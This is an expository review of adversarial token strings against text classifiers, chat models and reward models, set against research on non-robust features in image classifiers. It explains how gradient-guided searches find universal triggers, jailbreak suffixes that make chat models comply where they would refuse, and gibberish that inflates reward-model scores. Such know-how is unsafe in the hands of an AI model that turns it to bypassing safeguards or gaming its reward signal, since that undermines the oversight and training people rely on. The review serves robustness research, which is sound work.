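# Unreadable token strings as non-robust features in language and reward models

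## Text models, reward models and strings found by search

Unreadable strings are sequences of text fragments that mean nothing to a person but change what a language model or text classifier does. For example, a classifier that correctly labels a film review positive may label it negative when such a string is added to the front. Researchers have used automated search to find these strings for classifiers, chat models and the scoring models that developers use in training. It is unclear whether a string works because it contains a pattern that does go with negative reviews in the training data but is too faint or strange for people to notice, or because of a quirk in one model's parameters that corresponds to nothing in the data.

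A well-known account of image classifiers favours the first explanation. It holds that the models rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the right label but that people cannot see and small changes can destroy. Whether the same is true for text depends partly on where the strings come from, so it helps to know how text models take in input and how the searches work.

### Tokens, classifiers and chat models

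Before a text model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, often a word or part of a word. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) went through several of these vocabularies entry by entry in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They count about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and about 256,000 for models built on Google's Gemma. The entries include word fragments in many languages and alphabets, scraps of computer code, emoji, variations of whitespace and control tokens.

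The model represents each token as an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, and computes its output from these embeddings by arithmetic. It returns an output for any sequence of tokens from its vocabulary, even if they do not form a sentence.

A text classifier outputs a probability for each label, such as "positive" and "negative". Training adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to reduce a loss that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. A chat model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and it writes by picking one, appending it and repeating. Developers train it first on a lot of ordinary text, then to follow instructions and refuse requests for harmful help. The same weights produce the refusals and everything else the model writes, which is why an odd string in the input can affect whether it refuses.

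### Reward models and what their loss leaves open

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, meant to estimate how much people would like the answer. In the usual method, as Christian and colleagues describe it, people look at two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers train the reward model on many such choices, then use its scores to train a chat model to write answers that score well.

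The standard loss for one comparison comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

−log σ( r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected) )

Here x is the prompt, r is the reward model's score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a score difference into a probability. The loss is about 0.69 if the two answers score the same, 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

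The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to a given prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so a score has no absolute meaning. The formula also applies only to pairs that people actually compared, which contain answers that a person or a chat model wrote in earnest. Word salad rarely, if ever, appears in these pairs. No term in the loss therefore determines what word salad should score, although the trained model will still give it a score. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) connects this to underspecification, in which reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently on inputs unlike that data, so good performance on ordinary answers does not guarantee good performance on other inputs.

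### Three families of strings

The literature describes three main kinds of string. A universal trigger is a short token sequence that pushes a model to the same output when added to many different inputs. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng et al., 2019) named the idea and found triggers for classifiers, question-answering systems and an early text generator. An adversarial suffix is a sequence, found by search, that an attacker appends to a request so that a chat model complies where it would have refused. Reward-inflating gibberish is an unreadable answer that a reward model scores higher than a good one.

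### How the searches work

The simplest search tries every possible string, which is feasible when the string is a single token. Christian and colleagues used ten reward models to score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In at least two of the models, the highest-scoring tokens were ordinary, readable words. One model's top entries were mostly forms of "love", "wonder" and "hope", while another from the same developer ranked "freedom" first. Fragments of program code filled most of the bottom of the second model's list.

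Exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical as strings get longer. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives about 16 billion two-token strings and about two quadrillion three-token strings, and each needs its own run of the model. The computation required grows exponentially with the length of the string, as Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) state formally in *RLPrompt*.

Most later work avoids this computation with a shortcut from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which changes single characters to fool a classifier of news stories. Trying each possible character at each position would take a separate run of the classifier for every change. *HotFlip* instead uses the gradient of the loss, which gives the slope of the loss in every direction around the current input. One forward pass and one backward pass through the network produce the gradient, which can be used to estimate the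 effects of all the possible changes at once. In one example, a single wrong letter changed the classifier's label for a story from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence.

The same trick works on tokens. If e_old is the embedding of the token now in place, e_new the embedding of a possible replacement, and ∇L the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position, then the swap should change the loss by roughly

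(e_new − e_old) · ∇L

This is a first-order estimate, meaning that it treats the loss as a straight slope.

Take a toy sentiment classifier whose embeddings have just two numbers (real ones have hundreds or thousands). A trigger token with embedding (0, 0.5) stands in front of a positive review, and the search is trying to raise the classifier's loss on the correct label. The gradient at the trigger's position is (2, −1), so the loss should climb as the first coordinate grows and fall as the second grows. There are two candidate replacements:

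- Candidate A has embedding (1, 0). The difference from the current token is (1, −0.5), and the estimated gain is 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 2.5.
- Candidate B has embedding (0.2, −1). The difference is (0.2, −1.5), and the estimated gain is 2 × 0.2 + (−1) × (−1.5) = 1.9.

The slope favors A, but it is only accurate close to the current embedding, and both candidates are some distance from it. So the search shortlists the tokens with the best estimates and runs the real model on each. Suppose the loss actually rises by 0.8 with A and by 1.4 with B. The search keeps B, moves to another position, and repeats the process until swaps stop raising the loss.

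Wallace and colleagues turned this into a search for universal triggers by averaging the gradient over a batch of inputs, so that a swap has to help across many reviews. They lower the loss on the label they want instead of raising the loss on the correct one, which only flips the sign. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the method behind most adversarial suffixes, also uses the gradient to propose swaps and keeps the ones that work. Its loss measures how far the chat model's reply is from a reply the attacker has chosen in advance. Christian and colleagues replaced that loss with a reward model's score, which let them search for high-scoring answers longer than one token.

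Reinforcement learning can find strings without a gradient from the target model. A second model proposes a string, the target's output determines a reward, and training makes the proposer more likely to produce strings like those that received high rewards. Deng and colleagues used this method for a benign purpose, to find short prompts that help a language model classify text when few labelled examples are available. Their proposer was a small language model with one trainable component inserted. They had to shape the reward carefully because a naive one can lead the proposer to accidental universal triggers, strings that drive every input towards a single label.

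### Why the strings come out unreadable

None of these objectives contains a term for readability. In the toy case, the estimate for a swap depends on the embeddings and the slope, and the check that follows depends on the real loss. Whether the new token forms a phrase with its neighbours matters only if that affects the model's output.

Readable strings are also rare among all the strings a search can reach. Suppose, generously, that 100 of 128,000 tokens would continue a sentence readably at each point. There are then about 10^20 readable ten-token strings out of about 10^51 in total, or roughly one in 10^31. Even if a readable string were a trillion times more likely to fool the model than an unreadable one, the unreadable strings that work would outnumber the readable ones that work by about 10^19 to one. Most unreadable strings do nothing of interest, and Zhang and colleagues found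 that tokens drawn at random score far below ordinary answers. But a search that optimizes only for what works will almost always end at an unreadable string, because nearly all strings are unreadable.

One of the longer searches by Christian and colleagues started from grammatical sentences saying that no thing is objectively the best and that everyone has their own preferences. It returned an ungrammatical jumble that still contained words about perception, subjectivity and enjoyment. The search kept the content that raised the score but lost the grammar, presumably because grammar added too little to the score.

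Deng and colleagues found prompts that improve a model's accuracy, and they describe these prompts as often "ungrammatical gibberish". So garbled text is not specific to attacks, because unconstrained search also produces it when the goal is helpful.

The clearest case of readability as a design choice comes from reinforcement learning against reward models. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model to produce high-scoring answers, but placed a fixed scrambling step between that model and the reward model, so that each token it wrote became some other token before scoring. The strings were bound to be unreadable. They contrast this with Adv-RM, an earlier attack which also used reinforcement learning but had no scrambling step, and whose answers stayed in natural language. (The two attacks differ in another way too, since Adv-RM also looked for answers on which several reward models disagree,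 so this is not a controlled comparison.)

A model's response to a meaningless string is not enough to show that the model uses a feature of text that no human uses. It may use such a feature, but the string would be just as meaningless if the model were responding to one ordinary word buried in it. The string's unreadability is partly a result of the search, which did not select for readable text.

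### Searches that keep the text fluent

If unreadability comes from the search, then adding a term for fluency should produce readable strings that still work. Several groups have tried it. Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020), in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, looked for texts that a model scores as similar to a given text although the two have nothing to do with each other. Their objective has an explicit dial:

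(1 − β) × similarity + β × log-probability under a language model

At β = 0, the search uses only the similarity score and produces nonsense. When β is above zero, the search also favours text to which a language model assigns high probability, and the paper's best version produces fairly natural sentences.

The effect of requiring natural-looking text varied a lot by task. On one collection of paraphrase pairs, nonsense fooled the model 97.8% of the time and natural-looking text 98.6%. On a second collection, the figures were 97.3% and 88.8%. In a summarisation task, where the aim was to make the planted sentence the top-ranked summary of a news article, nonsense succeeded 99.4% of the time and natural-looking text only 30.4%. The search vocabulary excluded words related to the target text, so the fluent strings did not succeed by repeating it, and a person can read them without understanding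 why they work.

They also tried a cruder constraint that raised the language model's probability partly by padding the string with very common words. The resulting strings passed a filter for improbable text but were even less fluent than those found without a constraint. A language model's probability is a usable proxy for readability, but search can exploit it too.

The closest comparison for universal triggers is by Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*. They used a text generator that turns a list of random numbers into a phrase, and searched over those numbers rather than over tokens, staying near the starting point so that the output remained phrase-like. They compared their triggers with those from the unconstrained method of Wallace and colleagues on film reviews and on natural language inference, a task in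 which the model classifies whether a second sentence follows from a first (entailment), contradicts it, or neither (neutral). The table gives the classifier's accuracy with eight-word triggers, where lower accuracy means a stronger trigger.

| Inputs | No trigger | Unconstrained trigger | Fluent trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 89.00% | 15.51% | 26.95% |
| Negative reviews | 82.57% | 2.85% | 8.55% |
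| Entailment pairs | 89.76% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Neutral pairs | 86.52% | 0.00% | 3.26% |
| Contradiction pairs | 79.83% | 23.02% | 26.78% |

The fluent triggers are somewhat weaker than the unconstrained ones but keep most of their effect. They are only relatively fluent, and many read like bad translations. When raters saw triggers attached to ordinary text, they judged 44% of the fluent ones natural, compared with 23% of the unconstrained ones and 83% of untouched text.

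One would expect readable strings to be somewhat weaker, since they are a subset of all strings and the best readable string can at most equal the best string overall. But a search is not guaranteed to find the best string in either set, which is probably why the constrained search occasionally does slightly better, as on the first set of paraphrases.

In a more recent short project paper, *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) found triggers that are plain insults and plain praise, which makes the result weaker than it looks. They kept the token search but allowed only words that fit common part-of-speech patterns, such as adverb, adjective, noun. They also penalised perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. Their three-word triggers cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy from 0.91 to 0.04 on positive reviews and from 0.89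 to 0.12 on negative ones. But a person can understand why a classifier would label a favourable review negative when it opens with insults. In the same experiments, one blunt negative word, repeated three times and chosen without a search, cut accuracy on positive reviews to 0.38.

Wallace and colleagues and the team behind the table both banned a list of sentiment words from their triggers, which makes their results much more informative about hidden weaknesses. The ban also seems to be part of the reason the best-known sentiment triggers look so strange, along with the lack of a fluency term. When Arockiaraj and colleagues ran the older, unconstrained method without such a ban, it returned short runs of openly hostile or glowing adjectives that were ungrammatical but clear in meaning.

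## Non-robust features in image classifiers

An image classifier takes in three numbers for the colour of each pixel and outputs a probability for each class. Researchers have known for more than a decade that changes to these numbers too small for a person to notice can make an accurate classifier mistake a dog for a cat. An image altered this way is called an adversarial example. Most early explanations treated adversarial examples as defects caused by overfitting to the training data or by the large number of dimensions in the space of possible images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue instead that the small changes alter non-robust features, which are predictive but brittle patterns.

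Pixel values can change by any small amount, so an attacker can follow the gradient directly instead of using it to shortlist token swaps. The standard method, projected gradient descent, takes repeated steps along the gradient. If a step moves the image beyond a fixed distance from the original, the method moves it back within that limit.

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as "bird", "cat" and "truck". Ilyas and colleagues measure a change to an image by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10 they allow changes of length up to 0.5. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in an image, alters each by about 0.009, or roughly 2 of the 256 levels a standard image file can store.

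### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that takes an image and returns a number. A feature could measure how furry an animal looks, or something no language has a word for. Their definitions cover a task with two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1. They shift and scale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data.

A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

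E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and E is the average over the data distribution, the source of both training and test images. The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label, so ρ (rho) is a lower bound on how strongly the feature correlates with the label. A feature that correlates negatively becomes useful once its sign is flipped.

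A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

E[ inf over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

The new symbols describe an attacker who can alter each image x. Δ(x) is the set of permitted changes, for example all changes of length up to 0.5, and δ (delta) is one change from that set. The infimum, inf, is the lowest value that any permitted change can produce. The attacker chooses the worst δ separately for each image. γ (gamma) is a lower bound on the correlation that remains after the attack.

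A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0, so its average correlation with the label becomes negative under attack.

Suppose two features each take the value +1 or −1 on unaltered images. Feature A matches the label on 90% of images, so its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Feature B matches on 95%, so its usefulness is 0.9. If the permitted changes can move A by at most 0.3, its worst-case average is 0.5, and it is robustly useful. If the changes can move B by 2, its worst-case average is −1.1, and B is non-robust even though it predicts the label better on unaltered images.

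Standard training minimises the average loss on unaltered images. That average does not include δ, so it does not favour A over B. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each image with the worst loss that any permitted change can cause, which penalises reliance on B. People choose the set Δ to contain changes that do not change the correct label. Whether a feature counts as robust therefore depends on a human judgement about which images are "the same", which is why Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a human phenomenon.

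### A training set rebuilt from robust features

If brittle patterns in the data cause the weakness, removing them should produce a more robust classifier without changing the training method. Ilyas and colleagues could not delete features from photographs directly, so they used an adversarially trained classifier as a filter.

For each training image, say a frog, they picked a second training image at random. They altered the second image step by step until it produced nearly the same activations as the frog in the robust classifier's last hidden layer, then labeled the result "frog". Much of the second image's other content remained, but it could not help predict "frog" because they had picked the image at random. This assumes that the alteration leaves alone whatever the robust classifier does not use. Finally, they trained a new classifier on these "robustified" images in the standard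 way and tested it on the original test set.

A second set of images, built with a standard classifier as the filter, served as a control. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test images and under attacks of two sizes.

| Training | No attack | Length 0.25 | Length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
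| Standard, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The classifier trained on robustified images resisted far more attacks than the ordinary classifier, even though it was trained without any. Training on the control images gave almost no robustness, so the rebuilding procedure itself is not the cause. The pattern also held when the new classifier had a different architecture from the filter, which makes it unlikely that the images just encode the filter's weights. The training data therefore affect how vulnerable a classifier becomes. But the new classifier is still much less robust than the adversarially trained one, and researchers disagree about why.

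### The relabelling experiment

The more surprising experiment tests whether brittle features are enough to learn from on their own. It has four steps:

1. Train a standard classifier on the original images.
2. Give each training image a target class. In one version the target is random. In the other it is always the next class in the list, so that every bird gets the target "cat" and every cat gets the target "deer".
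3. Change each image by a length of at most 0.5 so that the classifier assigns it to the target class, and store it with the target as its label.
4. Train a new classifier from scratch on these images and labels, then test it on clean images with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with birds marked "cat". Ilyas and colleagues ran the experiment on CIFAR-10 and on a version of the larger ImageNet restricted to nine groups of animals. These are the accuracies on clean test images.

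| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, shifted targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 original classes in the nine groups are dogs, so a classifier that always answered "dog" could score much higher than one in nine.

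A new classifier could have learned from the shifted set that things with beaks and wings are cats, but it would then label clean birds "cat" and score close to zero. It could also have learned to detect the perturbation. If the perturbation only exploited an accident of the first classifier's weights, detecting it would not help on clean images, because real photographs of cats contain no trace of that accident. The result is therefore evidence that the perturbations added something that real photographs of cats also contain.

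Ilyas and colleagues also found that, on clean images, the new classifier gave the shifted answer (such as "cat" for a bird) 16.2% of the time and the correct answer 43.7% of the time. The brittle signal had more influence than the visible content, although both predicted the training labels. When they built the shifted set with a robust classifier, whose perturbations should contain little brittle signal, the new classifier gave the shifted answer 65.5% of the time and the correct one 5.8%.

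The result with random targets is weaker evidence than the 43.7% accuracy with shifted targets. Goh (2019) found in *Robust Feature Leakage* that robust features could account for at least 23.5% accuracy out of the 88% that a classifier reached with random targets. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) explains how this happens. Its example is a robust feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attack can move by only 0.1. Random targets make the feature's original value uncorrelated with the labels. The attack then raises the feature by 0.1 when the target is "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 when the target is "dog", which creates a faint correlation that a new classifier can learn. With shifted targets, the same change is too small to overcome the feature's original value, which still points to the wrong class.

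Another objection is that the relabelling experiment is a special case of learning from a model's errors. Eric Wallace, who also led the work on universal triggers, draws this conclusion in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019). He trained a new model on unmodified images whose labels were all wrong because they came from a model's errors, and it still did well on correctly labelled test images. Engstrom and colleagues accept the finding and fit it into their account. If a model labels a horse on grass "frog" because it associates green backgrounds with frogs, a new model trained on that label can learn the same association, which is partly correct.

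I find this reply persuasive as far as usefulness goes, but green grass is perfectly visible.

Successful relabelling shows that a model's errors carry information about useful features. The further claim that people cannot see those features depends on the size limit for the perturbations.

Ilyas and colleagues use the same idea to explain transfer, in which an adversarial example made for one model also fools others. Classifiers trained on similar data should learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that alters those features should fool all of them. To test this, they trained five architectures on the shifted set built from one network. Architectures that learned more from this set were also fooled more often by that network's adversarial examples.

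### A version with exact mathematics

The paper also solves a simple case in which each class is a Gaussian cloud of points, with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the points spread in each direction. The best classifier takes the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ, so it gives most weight to directions in which the classes are far apart relative to their spread. Suppose the first coordinate has means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has means of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The weights are then 1/1² = 1 and 0.1/0.05² = 40, and a typical point in the positive class scores 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5. Lowering the first coordinate by 0.2 leaves a score of 4.8, but lowering the second by 0.2 gives −3 and changes the predicted label. The second coordinate is a non-robust feature because a small change reverses it, even though it predicts the label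 better than the first. Ilyas and colleagues prove that vulnerability comes from this mismatch between the attacker's measure of distance and the one implied by the data, and that for a fixed total variance, vulnerability is smallest when the spread is equal in all directions. Adversarial training learns the correct means but overestimates the spread in the narrow directions, which lowers their weight and can make the classifier's gradients point more directly from one class to the other.

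### Adversarial examples that carry no useful feature

The relabelling result shows that standard attacks alter useful features. It leaves open whether other adversarial examples exist that do not. Nakkiran (2019) built some in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He trained a target classifier f and ten more classifiers f_i on the same task from different random starting weights, then searched for small changes that minimise

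L(f, x, target class) + average over i of L(f_i, x, correct class)

L is the loss. The first term rewards fooling the target classifier, and the second rewards keeping the other ten classifiers correct. The search avoids adding real features of the target class because the other ten classifiers should respond to those too.

With changes of length up to 2.5, these attacks fooled the target classifier 99.3% of the time but a freshly trained one only 1.7%. Standard attacks of the same size transferred 82.5% of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with shifted targets. In the table, the results with a limit of 0.5 come from Ilyas and colleagues, and those with a limit of 2.5 from Nakkiran. The networks also differed, so the figures are comparable only within each limit.

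| Perturbations in the training set | Length limit | Correct answers | Shifted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack on a standard classifier | 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Standard attack on a robust classifier | 0.5 | 5.8% | 65.5% |
| Standard attack on a standard classifier | 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring attack on a standard classifier | 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new classifier learned almost nothing about clean images from the non-transferring perturbations. It learned to associate the visible content with the wrong labels, as expected if the perturbations were quirks of one model.

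Nakkiran also made a toy dataset in which brittleness comes from overfitting. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the images have the wrong label. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel value. Once a neural network had fitted 99.9% of the training images, including the mislabelled ones, altering pixel values by 0.01 changed its prediction on almost every test image. The same network was robust after one pass through the data, before it had begun to memorise the wrong labels.

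Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, and a footnote in the original paper does say that other causes are possible. They had claimed that some adversarial examples would remain even after bugs were fixed. They also pointed out that the non-transferring examples fit their prediction, since perturbations that do not transfer should teach a new classifier little.

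One argument in their reply is less convincing. They argued that if standard attacks leaked only a little brittle signal, a new classifier would still rely mainly on visible content, whereas theirs relied mainly on the brittle signal. But when Nakkiran limited how much each pixel value could change, instead of the total length of the change, a new classifier trained on standard attacks gave the correct answer 23.7% of the time and the shifted answer 40.4% of the time. Useful brittle signal was present, but the visible content had more influence, so which of them dominates seems to depend on the attack.

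Nakkiran also calls the formal definition vacuous. For any robust feature f, one can define a feature f′ that equals f on every image in the data but takes the opposite value on slightly altered images that never occur naturally. This f′ is exactly as useful as f but not robust, so every dataset has non-robust features in this sense, including the black and white squares. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that the sum of a useful robust feature and a useless brittle one can also satisfy the definition. They address this with the shifted relabelling experiment, where an attack on such a mixture would flip only the useless part. The useful part would still point to the wrong class, so a new classifier would fail on clean images. The experiment is therefore a stricter test than the definition.

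### How many adversarial examples are of each kind

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, by Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), tries to sort individual adversarial images. For each attacked classifier, the researchers train four more with the same architecture and method but different random starting weights. They measure how far the average output of these four moves between the original image and the adversarial one, then divide by the typical distance between clean images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the four classifiers respond as if the image had really changed class, while a score near 0 means they hardly respond. Crawford and colleagues call images with scores near 0 adversarial bugs.

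For a standard classifier on CIFAR-10, the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.10 fell quickly as the permitted change to each pixel value grew:

| Permitted change per value | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Bugs account for most successful attacks when the limit on changes to the image is very small, and almost none when it is larger. Crawford and colleagues infer that bugs often need smaller changes than features do, but that gradient-based attacks tend to exploit features when the limit is large enough.

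Other evidence suggests that the two kinds differ in more than their scores. Random cropping, rotation and colour changes left 95.1% of ordinary adversarial images in their target class, but returned 85.7% of the non-transferring ones to their original class. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights whose loss changes little under small disturbances, cut the share of bugs at the smallest limit from 64.3% to 27.8%. The average length of change needed to alter features stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained classifier.

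Crawford and colleagues also repeated the relabelling experiment. They obtained 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with shifted ones. With non-transferring perturbations, these figures fell to 11.3% and 7.8%. This independently supports both sides' main results. The exact shares of bugs and features are less certain. The cut-off at 0.10 is arbitrary, and Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous spectrum. The score also assumes that separately trained classifiers learn the same features, so it would count a real pattern as a bug if only one classifier had learned it.

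### Whether the features are useful outside classification

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question how generally useful non-robust features are. They tested the features in methods that train without class labels: contrastive learning, which matches altered views of the same image; masked-image learning, which fills in hidden patches; and diffusion, which removes noise. The features lost much of their usefulness under these methods, which suggests that they may be shortcuts for supervised classification rather than general properties of what the images show. The relabelling result still holds, because its definition of usefulness concerns only whether a feature predicts the label.

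Li and colleagues also argue that robust features are not enough to make a model robust, since classifiers trained on robustified images are less robust than adversarially trained ones. Crawford and colleagues also found this gap, and it was large. With changes of up to 8/255 per value, accuracy was 61.6% for the adversarially trained classifier and 2.0% for the one trained on robustified images. But only 9.6% of the successful attacks on the second classifier scored below 0.10, so most of them appeared to use features. When Crawford and colleagues used that classifier as a filter to rebuild the images again, the results looked much more like the control images from a standard classifier than like robustified ones. They conclude that standard training found brittle features again in the robustified images, which would mean that the rebuilding procedure never fully removed them.

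### Superposition

A newer explanation places the weakness in how a network stores information. A network's layer represents concepts as directions in the space of its activations, and it can store more concepts than it has dimensions if some of the directions overlap. This is called superposition. (Researchers in this area call the stored concepts "features" too, but they need not predict any label.) If concept i is active with strength a_i and has direction v_i, then reading off concept j gives

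a_j + sum over i ≠ j of a_i (v_i · v_j)

The sum is interference from the other concepts. Suppose concept j has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 50 others. An ordinary image activates perhaps two of them at strength 1, which adds 0.2 to the reading. An attacker who activates all 50 at strength 0.2 adds 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1, as much as if concept j were present. The change would look like noise because the 50 concepts have nothing in common except their overlap with j.

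Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to represent 100 concepts in 20 dimensions and varied how rarely each concept appeared. Rarer concepts led to more superposition, which generally made the networks more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. In a real image classifier, adversarial training made activations easier to break down into separate concepts, which suggests less superposition. A strong attack also raised the average number of active concepts in the last stage from 126 to 351. But Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in a real network, so the evidence that it causes vulnerability comes from the small networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, treats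 their broader claim as a proposal.

One explanation of the relabelling result is that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful circuits. This seems to require an extra assumption, that the new classifier develops a similar pattern of overlaps even though it starts from random weights. Otherwise, training on those combinations would not help it classify clean images.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that this can happen. The researchers built an artificial task with an exact rule for the correct class, and counted an attack as successful only if the correct class stayed the same. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. When it had fewer, attacks succeeded and closely followed the directions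 predicted from the overlaps. If the inputs were uncorrelated, separately trained networks arranged their concepts differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. Strong correlations across the inputs made the arrangements nearly identical, and 98% of attacks transferred.

This complicates the use of transfer as a test. The attacks in the artificial task exploit compression, yet they can transfer almost perfectly, and they would probably count as using features of the data under the score that Crawford and colleagues use. Failure to transfer is good evidence that an attack exploits a quirk in one model, but an attack that transfers could be exploiting compression rather than features of the data.

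The evidence from realistic classifiers is more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output and compared each attack's effect on the other classes with the effect predicted from the overlaps. With a two-dimensional layer, the correlation was 0.89, but accuracy was only 58.7%. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16 and accuracy was 89.3%. Strong regularisation, which pushes weights towards zero, raised the correlation to 0.79 without a narrow layer. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but do not claim that it is necessary.

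Superposition and non-robust features could both contribute to brittleness. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer to store and so reduces the overlap. In its experiments, the dropped features had more interference on average than those that remained. Ilyas and colleagues attribute brittleness to the feature itself and the permitted changes, whereas in Stevinson and colleagues' account the same feature could be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on how each network stores it.

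Some adversarial images alter patterns that help classify new photographs, while others appear to exploit quirks of a single model. The proportion of each kind depends on the attack's size limit and the training method, even within CIFAR-10, so we cannot assume the same proportion for other kinds of data. The question is harder for text, because token replacement has no obvious equivalent to an image change too small to see.

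## What would count as a non-robust feature in text

In the image experiments, limiting the size of a change kept the correct label fixed, since a slightly altered bird is still a bird, and kept people from seeing the alteration. Ilyas and colleagues infer invisibility from brittleness when they call non-robust features "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". That inference does not hold for text, where anyone can see an added or replaced word, so brittleness and invisibility need separate evidence.

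### Four premises

If an unreadable string works through a non-robust feature, four things must be true:

1. The string contains a pattern that also occurs in the model's training data.
2. In those data, the pattern predicts the label.
3. The model responds to the string because of that pattern.
4. People cannot see the pattern as relevant, and permitted changes to the input break its link with the label.

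"Label" here means whatever the model learned to predict. For a reward model, the label is people's choice between two answers, so a pattern is predictive if it occurs more often in chosen answers than in rejected ones. For a chat model, the label is the next token, so the pattern would have to come before the relevant kind of reply more often than chance.

The pattern cannot be the whole string, because a ten-token sequence found by search almost certainly appears nowhere in the training data. It has to be something smaller or more abstract, such as one token, a pair of tokens or a style of writing. But if the pattern is too abstract, the claim becomes empty. A pattern defined as "whatever makes this classifier answer negative" occurs in the training data wherever the classifier gives that answer, and it predicts the label as well as the classifier does. The first two premises would then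 hold for any string that fools any accurate classifier, which is close to Nakkiran's complaint that the formal definition is vacuous. A researcher can avoid this by describing the pattern without mentioning the attacked model and counting how often it occurs in the data, or by running a text version of the relabelling experiment.

A string may contain a token that is common in negative reviews but work for some other reason. The most direct way to test whether the correlation is the cause is to remove it from the training data, retrain the model and see whether the string still works. A test that takes less compute is to keep the suspected pattern and replace the rest of the string.

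People can read a pattern without seeing that it is relevant to a task. For example, they can read the word "near", but few would guess that it favours one answer over another in a reasoning task. One workable way to test whether people see a pattern's relevance is to show them the pattern and the task and ask which label the pattern suggests.

### Which edits leave the label alone

Deciding which changes to permit is harder for text than for images. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, note that an indistinguishable change "lacks a clear analog in text". They list four constraints researchers use instead: the edit should preserve meaning, preserve grammar, change few characters, or not make a reader suspicious. The right constraint depends on the task. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves a sentence's meaning but changes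 the correct label if the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English.

Synonym substitution is the closest match to a small change in an image. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, define the permitted set for a text x with label y as

B(x, y) = { (x̃, y) : x̃_i is in S(x, i) for every position i }

where S(x, i) is a list containing the original word at position i and its approved substitutes. They took up to eight substitutes per word from a space of word vectors designed to keep antonyms apart, and used a language model to filter out nonsensical swaps. A typical film review in their data had about 10^31 permitted versions. An ordinary classifier's accuracy fell to 8% when an attacker could choose among them. Training that minimised an upper bound on the worst-case loss gave 75%.

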